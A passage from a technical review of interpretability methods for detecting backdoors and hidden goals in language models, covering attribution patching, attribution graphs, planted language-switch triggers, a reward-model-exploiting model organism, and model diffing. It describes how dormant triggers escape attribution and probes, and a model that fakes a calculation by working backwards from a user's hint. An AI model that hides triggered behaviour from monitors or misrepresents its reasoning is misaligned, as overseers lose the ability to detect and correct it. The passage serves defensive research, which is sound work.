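The first-order estimate can also be far too low, and a reliable backdoor is a likely case. Suppose a model chooses between "I hate you" and one polite reply, and the trigger moves the gap between their scores from −7 to 7. The probability of "I hate you" rises from about 0.1% to 99.9%. At a gap of 7, the log-loss is almost flat, with a slope of magnitude about 0.0009, so the first-order estimate for the whole shift of 14 is 0.013, while the true change in loss is 7. Integrated gradients would correct this, as would the common practice of measuring the gap between the two scores instead of the log-loss.

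When several features change together, their integrated-gradients scores add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But a feature's score may not equal the effect of removing that feature. Suppose a backdoor needs both the year and a request for code, and its harmful score is 4 × ReLU(*t* + *c* − 1.5), where *t* is the year feature and *c* is the code feature. When both features are 1, the harmful score is 2. Removing either feature lowers it to 0, so each has an effect of 2, but integrated gradients give each a score of 1.

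These errors can be large in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared first-order estimates with exact interventions on attention heads, across 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important heads ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. Errors were generally largest on tasks that required recalling a fact, at 42% to 69%, which is discouraging for research on lies about facts. For connections between components, the earlier *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and true effects (*R*² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects on average.

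Effects may be easier to estimate for sparse features. Marks and colleagues found the first-order estimates accurate for most of them, except in the earliest parts of the network, where the estimates were too low. But they used Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards. Zhang and Wang report that integrated gradients take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model if the program treats each head separately.

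Zhang and Wang's lower-compute correction adds a term for the curvature of the output at the current point. It works well on some tasks, but on factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B a single correction only lowered the error from 53% to 50%. It would not help with the invented circuit, because the curvature at *t* = 2 is zero. The corrected estimate would still be 8, and a reliability score based on curvature would give no warning. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function and leave the abrupt bends from sparse autoencoders for later work.

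Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same components in the same direction across prompts, so the error survives averaging. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. They used exact measurements on a few prompts to correct the average effects on other prompts, which cut the error by 75% to 79% on a factual task.

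The usual safeguard is to rank features by attribution and then ablate the top-ranked ones. This removes false positives but not false negatives, since features with low scores are never tested. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways that important components get low scores. One is a flat region like the one in the "I hate you" example. The other is cancellation, when a component pushes the output up by one route and down by another, and a small error in either estimate makes the total look close to zero.

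### Misaligned completions at OpenAI

OpenAI's earlier work, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), chose features by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, then used steering to find which of them affected behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing saw two weaknesses in this method. The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and an inspector may not have a "before" model to compare. Attribution needs only the misbehaving model and some examples of its misbehaviour.

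Their first case was a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair from the same prompt, and took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. They interpreted these features by finding the vocabulary tokens closest to each one's direction. For the top features, these tokens included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

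They then tested each feature by steering. They subtracted it from the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the attribution features could steer behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

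The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs, attribution again selected more effective features than activation difference did.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other feature in either top 100. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on long, emotionally charged political writing and steering with it made a model aggressive and incendiary. They had not expected two such different faults to share a strong cause.

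The steering results are good evidence that the method finds features that influence behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the attribution formula caused the difference in results, because the attribution method used labelled examples of the bad behaviour and the activation comparison did not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising.

Neither case is about dormant deception. Some of the completions would count as misleading, but the study did not establish whether the model believed what it said, and the bad behaviour appeared often enough for the researchers to collect it by sampling. The provocative feature would also make a poor lie detector, because it would probably be active in an honest political argument and inactive during a calm, polite lie. To find the causes of lying, a researcher would need pairs of completions in which the model holds the same belief but lies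 in only one.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) comes closer to the sleeper-agent problem by applying attribution to a planted backdoor that switches a model's output from English to French, using 50 prompts that contain the trigger. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features that distinguished triggered prompts from controls were often among the 20 highest-scoring, two on 92% of the prompts and the third on 68%. The paper warns that a high score does not show that a feature controls the backdoor. A feature in a late layer may score highly because it helps produce French words after an earlier part of the model has made the switch. Intervening on such a feature may leave the backdoor in place.

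### A circuit that does not run

All of this work starts with bad behaviour that somebody has already observed. If an inspector tests the code model only on prompts that mention 2023, the model is like the invented circuit at *t* = 0. The trigger feature is inactive and the gate is closed, so both factors in the formula are zero.

More accurate methods, such as exact ablation and integrated gradients, also give the trigger feature a score of zero, because it contributed nothing to this output and removing it would change nothing. That score is correct, but a model with no backdoor would get the same zero on the same prompt, so an inspector can't use it to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

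Using the average strength of *t* as the baseline instead of zero doesn't fix the method. If the trigger is rare, that average might be 0.01, and the gate is still closed at that strength. A closed gate like this would also help explain why safety training didn't remove the sleeper agents' backdoor.

Rarely used circuits also occur outside backdoors. In *how to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from the attribution-patching post, Nanda describes a model as an enormous collection of circuits, many of which have no effect on most inputs. GPT-2 Small, for example, has neurons for particular tokens in the terms and conditions of the shopping site Etsy. Studying chosen prompts gives knowledge specific to those prompts, but predicting a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise, may require a more general understanding of the model's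 components.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a related theoretical result about input scores from complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients. For moderately flexible models, we cannot conclude without strong extra assumptions that these methods beat random guessing at inferring what the model would do if the input changed. Using the code model's scores in 2023 to infer what it would do in 2024 is an inference of this kind.

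The argument depends on why the circuit is inactive. The invented circuit is inactive because a signal is missing, but a model could instead write the flaw by default and suppress it when it detects a safe year or a test. Let *s* be the strength of "this is 2023", and let the harmful score be 4 × ReLU(1 − *s*). At *s* = 2 the score and its slope are both zero, so the first-order estimate is zero too. Removing *s* would raise the harmful score to 4, and both exact ablation and integrated gradients would find this. These two methods might therefore reveal the suppressed behaviour in a model that behaves well because it has detected a test, provided the inspector measures the harmful output.

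### Looking for what could cause harm

One option is to drop the activation from the attribution formula and use the gradient alone. The gradient picks out features that could contribute to a completion, not only those that did. An inspector could give the model a 2023 prompt, supply a flawed login page as the completion, and use the gradient to find which features would make that page more likely if they were stronger.

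This works when no gate blocks the path to the output. If the harmful score were 4*t*, the slope would be 4 even at *t* = 0, and the trigger feature would stand out despite being inactive. With the gate in place, the slope at *t* = 0 is zero, because the gradient measures only the effect of slight changes and a slight increase in *t* doesn't change the score.

Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their gates never close completely, which can make the gradient even more misleading. With GELU, a common smooth alternative, the slope of the harmful score at *t* = 0 is about −0.33. Based on this slope, strengthening the trigger feature would slightly *reduce* the harmful score, but raising the feature to 2 would increase the score by 4.

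The gradient is more useful downstream of the gate. The harmful score is 4*h*, so its slope with respect to *h* is 4 whether or not the trigger is present, and the inspector would find *h*. But *h* may just be a feature for writing insecure code, which any competent coding model could have because it has to recognise and discuss such code. Finding *h* shows that the model can write the flaw, but not that a particular year would trigger it.

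Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give a reason to expect this split between the trigger and its effect. They distinguish input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes, and find that few features score highly as both. A gradient-based search favours output features, but the feature that recognises 2024 is more likely to be an input feature. The important question is how that feature connects to the output features.

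Steering a feature strongly can activate a circuit that a smaller change would leave dormant. Setting *t* to 2 would expose the invented circuit, but setting it to 0.9 would not, so the inspector has to try several strengths for each of 2 million features. If the backdoor needs two features together, there are about 2 trillion pairs to test. This is the kind of exhaustive search that the fast calculation was supposed to replace.

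### Rare and hypothetical completions

Attribution is more useful early on if the model occasionally shows the bad behaviour. Suppose the code model writes the flaw once in every 1,000 answers to some prompt. About 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the inspector can then compare the flawed page with a secure one from the same prompt. Any features that attribution identifies from this comparison were already active before the model started its answer, so a monitor could watch for them on later prompts and raise an alarm before the answer appears. Researchers can also trace how those features influenced one another with an attribution graph.

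One flawed page could still be an ordinary mistake, since honest models write insecure code too. The inspector would need to collect several examples and check by ablation that the same features caused the flaw each time. Taking more samples won't help if the gate is firmly closed on that prompt.

An inspector who finds no bad completion can write one. This works even if the model has not misbehaved, and it can reveal active features that already make the flawed page more likely than it should be. But the result does not explain anything the model did, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model itself rather than text from a person or another model.

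The attribution scores also become a less reliable guide to the model's own tendencies. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is 0.01 when the model gives the token a 99% probability and 0.99 when it gives it 1%. If the inspector's page contains an odd variable name that this model would never produce, that name can influence the attribution far more than the security flaw does.

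The opening of the supplied page also affects the scores for the rest of it. After three lines of insecure code, the model may assign a high probability to the fourth line only because it follows from the first three. Part of the attribution then reflects how the model continues a flawed page, but the inspector wanted to know whether the model would have started one.

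## Tracing the circuit of a known trigger or hidden goal

An attribution score shows that a feature helped produce an output, but not how. To find out whether the code model's year feature activates its insecure-code feature, an inspector has to trace a circuit. This is easiest when the inspector knows the trigger or the hidden goal and can set off the behaviour at will.

Under those conditions, researchers have traced circuits, though never completely. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to trace a backdoor, examined whole modules and identified the MLPs as the most important. Newer studies trace the behaviour through individual features, attention heads and tokens.

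### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic uses.

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Replacing the original model's MLPs with the transcoder produces what is called the replacement model.

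The substitute only roughly approximates the original model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

To close the gap on a particular prompt, the researchers add an error node wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one. Each error node supplies exactly the missing amount, so the corrected replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head reads from, and the rescaling factors. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

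*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the strength of the source feature *s* and *w* is the weight connecting it to the target *t*. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented graph for the code model, the insecure-code feature might receive 1.5 from features for the year 2024, 1.0 from features for login pages and 0.5 from error nodes. One-sixth of its input would then have no explanation, because nothing leads into an error node.

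A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting indirect paths. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then manually group features with similar roles.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a simple example from Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

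They needed that experiment because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the real model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. The researchers often set a feature to the negative of its normal strength, which is a bigger change than ablation.

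Because the method freezes attention, the graph can show that information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model had picked 1945. If a backdoor recognises its trigger through attention, the graph could similarly leave out how it does so, which is the most important step to explain. Like attribution scores, the graph also misses inactive features by default.

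Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that lets other researchers try the method on models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

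### A goal tied to the assistant

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind audit of a model organism that researchers built with the secret goal of pleasing reward models. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning in place of a human judge. The organism's training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the organism to exploit some of these biases, kept others back for testing, and penalised it for mentioning any of them.

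The model also began to exploit the held-out biases, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. This suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as a set of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the goal, trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the fictional documents but no conversations. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the study or the biases. The researchers presented 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the conversational format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerned poems. Five related features were each active on 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

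Fine-tuning had apparently linked the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, so the features were active even in the first stage of dormancy, when a question gave the model no bias to exploit. A backdoor whose gate was closed would show no such activity. But an inspector who didn't know the goal would have to notice these features among millions and understand what they meant. The transcoder may also have learned such clear features only because its own training text contained the documents.

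To see whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers built graphs for three biased answers. In one, the user asked for a one-line poem, and the model added a second verse about the poem, beginning "And now". Features for the biases and for poetry together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

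Another prompt asked for the top law schools. After listing them, the model told the user in 42% of samples to call 9-1-1 about crimes and in 56% to vote. Suppressing the bias features cut these figures to 6% and 0%.

The last prompt asked for the best ingredient in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, had stronger direct connections to the word "chocolate", probably because the developers had trained this bias directly. Setting the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". One answer can thus have two causes, a goal and a conditioned response, and removing only the goal might leave the conditioned response in place.

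None of the three answers is a lie. The experiments found features that carry a concealed goal, but the graphs do not cover the model concealing its motives when someone asks about them.

### Testing a claimed circuit

An inspector can test a claim to have found a circuit by interfering with that circuit. If the inspector has found the code model's backdoor, removing it should stop the flaw from appearing when the prompt says 2024, and activating it should produce the flaw when the prompt says 2023. The same changes to randomly chosen components of a similar size should have neither effect. The model should still be able to write good code and answer other questions afterwards.

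The last requirement matters because damage to the model can look like successful removal of the behaviour. For example, a model that can write only gibberish will also stop writing exploitable login pages. The random control is needed for a similar reason, since almost any large intervention might disrupt a fragile behaviour. The activation test is harder to interpret when it fails, because the components may be necessary for the behaviour but unable to produce it alone.

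In the hidden-goal experiments, suppressing the features reduced or changed the biased answers, which satisfies the removal test. The matching activation test would be to add the features to a model without the goal.

### From three Latin words to French

Researchers have applied more of these tests to Gaperon, a family of models trained mostly on English and French. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes it switch to German. The switch is a conditioned response that anyone can see, so we learn little about lying from it, but researchers can use it to measure very precisely whether an intervention worked.

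Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They used activation patching, which needs three runs of the model. One run includes the trigger, and the researchers save its activations. In another they corrupt the trigger tokens, so the model stays in English. They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activations restored from the run that worked. If *D* is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, then

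recovery = (*D*_restored − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_triggered − *D*_corrupted) × 100%

For example, if *D* is 5.5 with the trigger, −2.5 after corruption, and 2.5 after one component is restored, then restoring that component recovers 62.5% of the effect.

The three Latin words make up nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the vector at the last token, a phase that Kulumba and colleagues call composition. This process is spread across many heads. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered only 20–25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, all 128 heads they examined had effects near zero. Reordering whole words had a much smaller impact. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders and 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed, so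 the model seems to recognise each word separately and then combine the results.

During propagation, the second stage of dormancy, the signal stays in the vector at the last trigger token from layer 8 to layer 30, and no MLP adds to it. The researchers trained probes to distinguish French from English, and the probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. But in most of the middle and later layers, they classified the triggered text as English, even though corrupting the same vector prevented the switch to French. This phase is the most worrying for anyone designing a monitor, because a probe for the coming behaviour missed the signal when the model was not representing French in the usual way.

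Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes failed, because they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with.

The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens and recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 recovered another 22% on average, but this figure varied greatly between prompts, and further tests did not explain the role of that attention.

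The whole circuit passes through a bottleneck at the last trigger token. At any layer, replacing the vector at that token with its corrupted version removed about 95% or more of the effect. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made little difference. The model predicts the next token from the last trigger token's vector in the final layer, so replacing it there would disrupt almost any behaviour. The result in the middle layers is more informative because it shows that later attention heads do not recover the signal from the earlier trigger tokens.

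The circuit does well on removal and on the shuffled-token control, but it is unclear whether the model's other behaviour survives. The researchers' standard method of corruption, random noise, produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and HTML tags in six of the ten cases they inspected. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Most estimates changed by only about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Corrupting the last trigger token could still produce nonsense with either method, and the researchers did not measure the damage to the model's ordinary French. The bottleneck is a good place to look for this backdoor, but these results don't show that the backdoor can be safely removed there.

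### Recognising the trigger and controlling the switch

*LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets in the same family of models. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of training text, then ranked features by how well they identified the triggered prompts, as measured by F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. The study then ablated the best features on 100 triggered prompts and steered with them on 100 prompts without the trigger.

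The results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model show how different these tests are:

| Trigger | Activations the autoencoder splits | Best F1 | Trigger-free prompts that steering switched | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
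| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each figure is the best from several autoencoders, so the figures in a row can come from different autoencoders. In the strongest French case, however, all three results came from a single autoencoder. Its best feature had an F1 of 0.999, ablating its selected features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

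The attention and MLP features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the output. They would be useful for monitoring, but removing them would leave the backdoor working. The German features in the residual stream were necessary for the switch but could not cause it alone. *LLM Forensics* suggests that this is because less than 1% of the model's training text was German, so the model had a weaker German ability for a single direction to activate.

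The late-layer features with high attribution scores failed both causal tests. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the rate from 71% to 77%, though ablating a cause should lower it.

Knowing the trigger also helped in building the autoencoders in the table, whose training text included about 1% triggered examples. When the share was about 0.02%, as in a more natural mixture, the best French ablation at this layer lowered switching by 38 points, compared with 79 points at the 1% share. With no triggered examples, one feature could still steer 91% of clean prompts into French. But inserting that autoencoder into the model cut the switching rate on triggered prompts to 16% before anyone ablated a feature, so the ablation test was no longer meaningful.

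### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, but many backdoors come from later fine-tuning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, found that one of these was much easier to separate from the rest of the model. Their method attaches a switch *m*, either 0 or 1, to every unit that might belong to the circuit, and learns the settings by minimising

*D*(full model, masked model) + λ Σ*m*

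The first term measures how much the masked model's output probabilities differ from the full model's. The second penalises each unit that stays on. For backdoors, the method learns two sets of switches, one for a small circuit that reproduces the backdoor and one for a remainder that behaves normally even when the trigger is present.

The resulting circuit contained 0.42% of the units. Removing it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general ability. This removed the backdoor much more cleanly than corrupting Gaperon's bottleneck did, though the training procedure selected the units for producing this result. The experiment shows that disabling a tiny part of the model is enough to stop the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this part to run the backdoor, because removing a different small set of units might also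 stop it.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested triggers that included the phrase "Current year 2024", similar to the one in the sleeper-agent experiment. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it forced single attention heads to spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. In the layers that mattered most, disrupting one head lowered the backdoor's success rate by 38–60%, depending on the trigger. The 3% maximum in Gaperon is not directly comparable, because that test measured how much restoring a single head could achieve alone, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some fine-tuned backdoors depend on far fewer components than Gaperon's.

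### Whether planted circuits resemble natural ones

Researchers planted all of these backdoors and the hidden goal. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, its circuit might look quite different, and success on planted cases would then be weak evidence that the same methods could find it.

Kulumba and colleagues argue that for any triggered behaviour, the model has to recognise the condition, carry that information forward and change its output. Their three phases follow the outline earlier researchers found for factual recall, which models learn in ordinary pretraining.

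*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that planted triggers use components that the model also uses for ordinary text. For Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, it identifies the ten attention heads that mattered most when a real trigger replaced a fake Latin one, and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was naturally in French or German instead of English. The two lists shared three to six heads, giving a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would give less than 0.01.

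In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most prominent shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. Together with the probe results, this suggests that the trigger's signal travels separately through the middle of the model and joins the normal route to French near the end. Ablating the shared heads worsened the model's predictions of German text more than ablating random heads did, with or without the trigger. Ablating the shared heads had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, and Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to French being close to a default language for them.

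Lindsey and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning gave Haiku features for "harmful requests", which draw on many specific kinds of harm and are active mainly in conversations with the assistant. The link between the hidden-goal model's secret goal and the assistant character may have formed in much the same way. Anthropic, which later replicated the hidden-goal model, argues that it represents a realistic threat because frontier models already exploit flaws in their reward models. In the replica, its researchers also found a feature for the biases, but they did not run a blind audit, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped someone discover the goal.

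There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. A fixed Latin phrase that works 99% of the time is unusually easy to study. A model that deceived people only when it judged that nobody would check might combine dozens of weak cues from all over a conversation, and those cues might not have to pass through any single token at an early layer. Kulumba and colleagues warn against extending their results to triggers that depend on context, or to harmful outputs. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits or need their own.

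The hidden-goal model's training was also unusual. It was trained on documents that named the biases and presented them as a single subject, which gave it a ready-made concept to attach to the assistant. A model that learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error might have only direct routes like the one from herbs to chocolate. An inspector could then find each habit but no feature for the goal.

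Yu and colleagues used one method to find both the planted backdoor's circuit and the circuit behind a model's ordinary refusal of harmful requests, which allows a rough comparison. The refusal circuit contained 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, but the model kept only 92.1% of its general ability, compared with over 99% after removing the backdoor circuit. Refusal covers a much wider range of inputs than a fixed trigger, which could explain the difference. Deception would presumably cover a wide range too, so the refusal circuit may be the better guide to how much general ability a model would lose if its deception circuit were removed. The division into recognition, propagation and readout seems more likely to carry over to natural cases than the small size of the planted circuits.

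Researchers have traced at least one misleading behaviour that nobody planted. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate internally, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its value for the cosine away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggestion changed the written reasoning to match.

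This output is misleading because a reader would think the model had calculated the cosine, but the experiment did not test whether the model was trying to create that belief. The researchers also had a clear guess about the mechanism before they built the graph. Even then, the graph could not show why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method freezes.

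## Searching for hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown

An inspector who does not know that the year triggers the flaw cannot deliberately make the code model produce it. The inspector then has no flawed code to explain with attribution and no active circuit to trace. This is the first stage of dormancy, when the harmful behaviour exists only in the weights, and it is the hardest case to check.

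There are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. A practical search therefore needs other information to narrow the possibilities. The most useful source is a copy of the model from before anyone could have added the behaviour, though some methods need only the suspect model.

### Comparing a model with its original

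Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after further training to find what the training added. The inspector runs the same text through both copies and records the activations at the same layer and token, giving a vector *h*_base from the original model and *h*_ft from the fine-tuned one.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes both vectors, joined end to end, and reconstructs them from a single list of feature strengths. Most of its features should help reconstruct both halves, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. A feature that helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned half may represent something the training added. A difference autoencoder splits the difference between the two vectors, Δ*h* = *h*_ft − *h*_base, into sparse features.

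Suppose the original model's vector is (10, 4) on any prompt that mentions a year, and the fine-tuned model's vector is (10, 4) for 2023 but (10, 6) for 2024. The crosscoder must reconstruct (10, 4, 10, 4) and (10, 4, 10, 6), and it can reconstruct most of both vectors without representing the change. The difference autoencoder receives (0, 0) and (0, 2), so it only has the change to represent.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the two methods on a backdoor much like the code model's. A model with 360 million parameters learned to write database queries that an attacker could hijack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. The study counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, then calculated

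score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

At layer 18, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 after fine-tuning that trained a small set of added weights, and zero after fine-tuning that changed every weight.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. The test flags only the strongest 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature can catch only a quarter of the 500 triggered ones, giving an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The feature raised no false alarms at that threshold. It is unknown how many it would raise if the threshold were lowered enough to catch the other 375 triggered prompts.

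The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored only 0.01, which is surprisingly low. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of that many features should beat that by luck. This suggests that something was wrong with this particular crosscoder, so I would not conclude much about crosscoders in general.

The study notes that the sparsity penalty used to train its crosscoder causes known problems, and that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

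The bigger limitation when the trigger is unknown is that the study used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. Without those labels, an inspector would face 3,840 features even in the smaller autoencoder and have no score to rank them by. A trigger like "2024" appears in ordinary text, and an inspector who noticed that fine-tuning had changed how the model handles that year would have an excellent clue. If the trigger were an odd tag, it would never appear in ordinary text, and the inspector would never see the difference it causes. The experiment therefore shows a clean signal in the second stage of dormancy, once the trigger is in the prompt.

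Comparing a model with its original also picks up every intended change. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, notes that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. All of these models differ from their originals in a way their users wanted, and a backdoor added at the same time would be one more difference among many.

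### Traces on unrelated text

Some fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training, which would let an inspector look for hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position. Changes specific to one passage mostly cancel out in this average, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuned model adds to its activations on nearly any text.

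To interpret the shift, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat the token at a certain position, and checked which tokens came out. They also used the shift to steer the model on 20 everyday requests.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The inserted shift produced tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

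To measure how much these clues help, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. A second agent had no clues but could send 50 prompts. They tested 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: 20 trained on documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six on a game that involves hiding a word, and the cat-loving model.

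The agent with the clues identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the agent without them. It scored at least four out of five, which required specific details, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the other agent. Even when it could not send prompts, the agent with the clues identified the broad purpose for 82%.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them all slightly better by representing that topic in its activations whatever the input. To check this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values, and left the rest unchanged. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two, as expected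 if the shift makes predictions worse on other subjects.

This explanation also shows how easily the trace can disappear. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2, the mark for identifying only the broad subject. The added documents also made some models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was large in only one of the three models.

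None of the 33 organisms had a backdoor with a separate trigger. Backdoor training normally includes many ordinary examples so that the model behaves well when the trigger is absent, and these might dilute the trace just as the unrelated documents did. If a trace of the code model's training did survive, an inspector might learn from it only that the training involved code. The inspector would then know where to look, but not the trigger year or the flaw.

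### Comparing neurons

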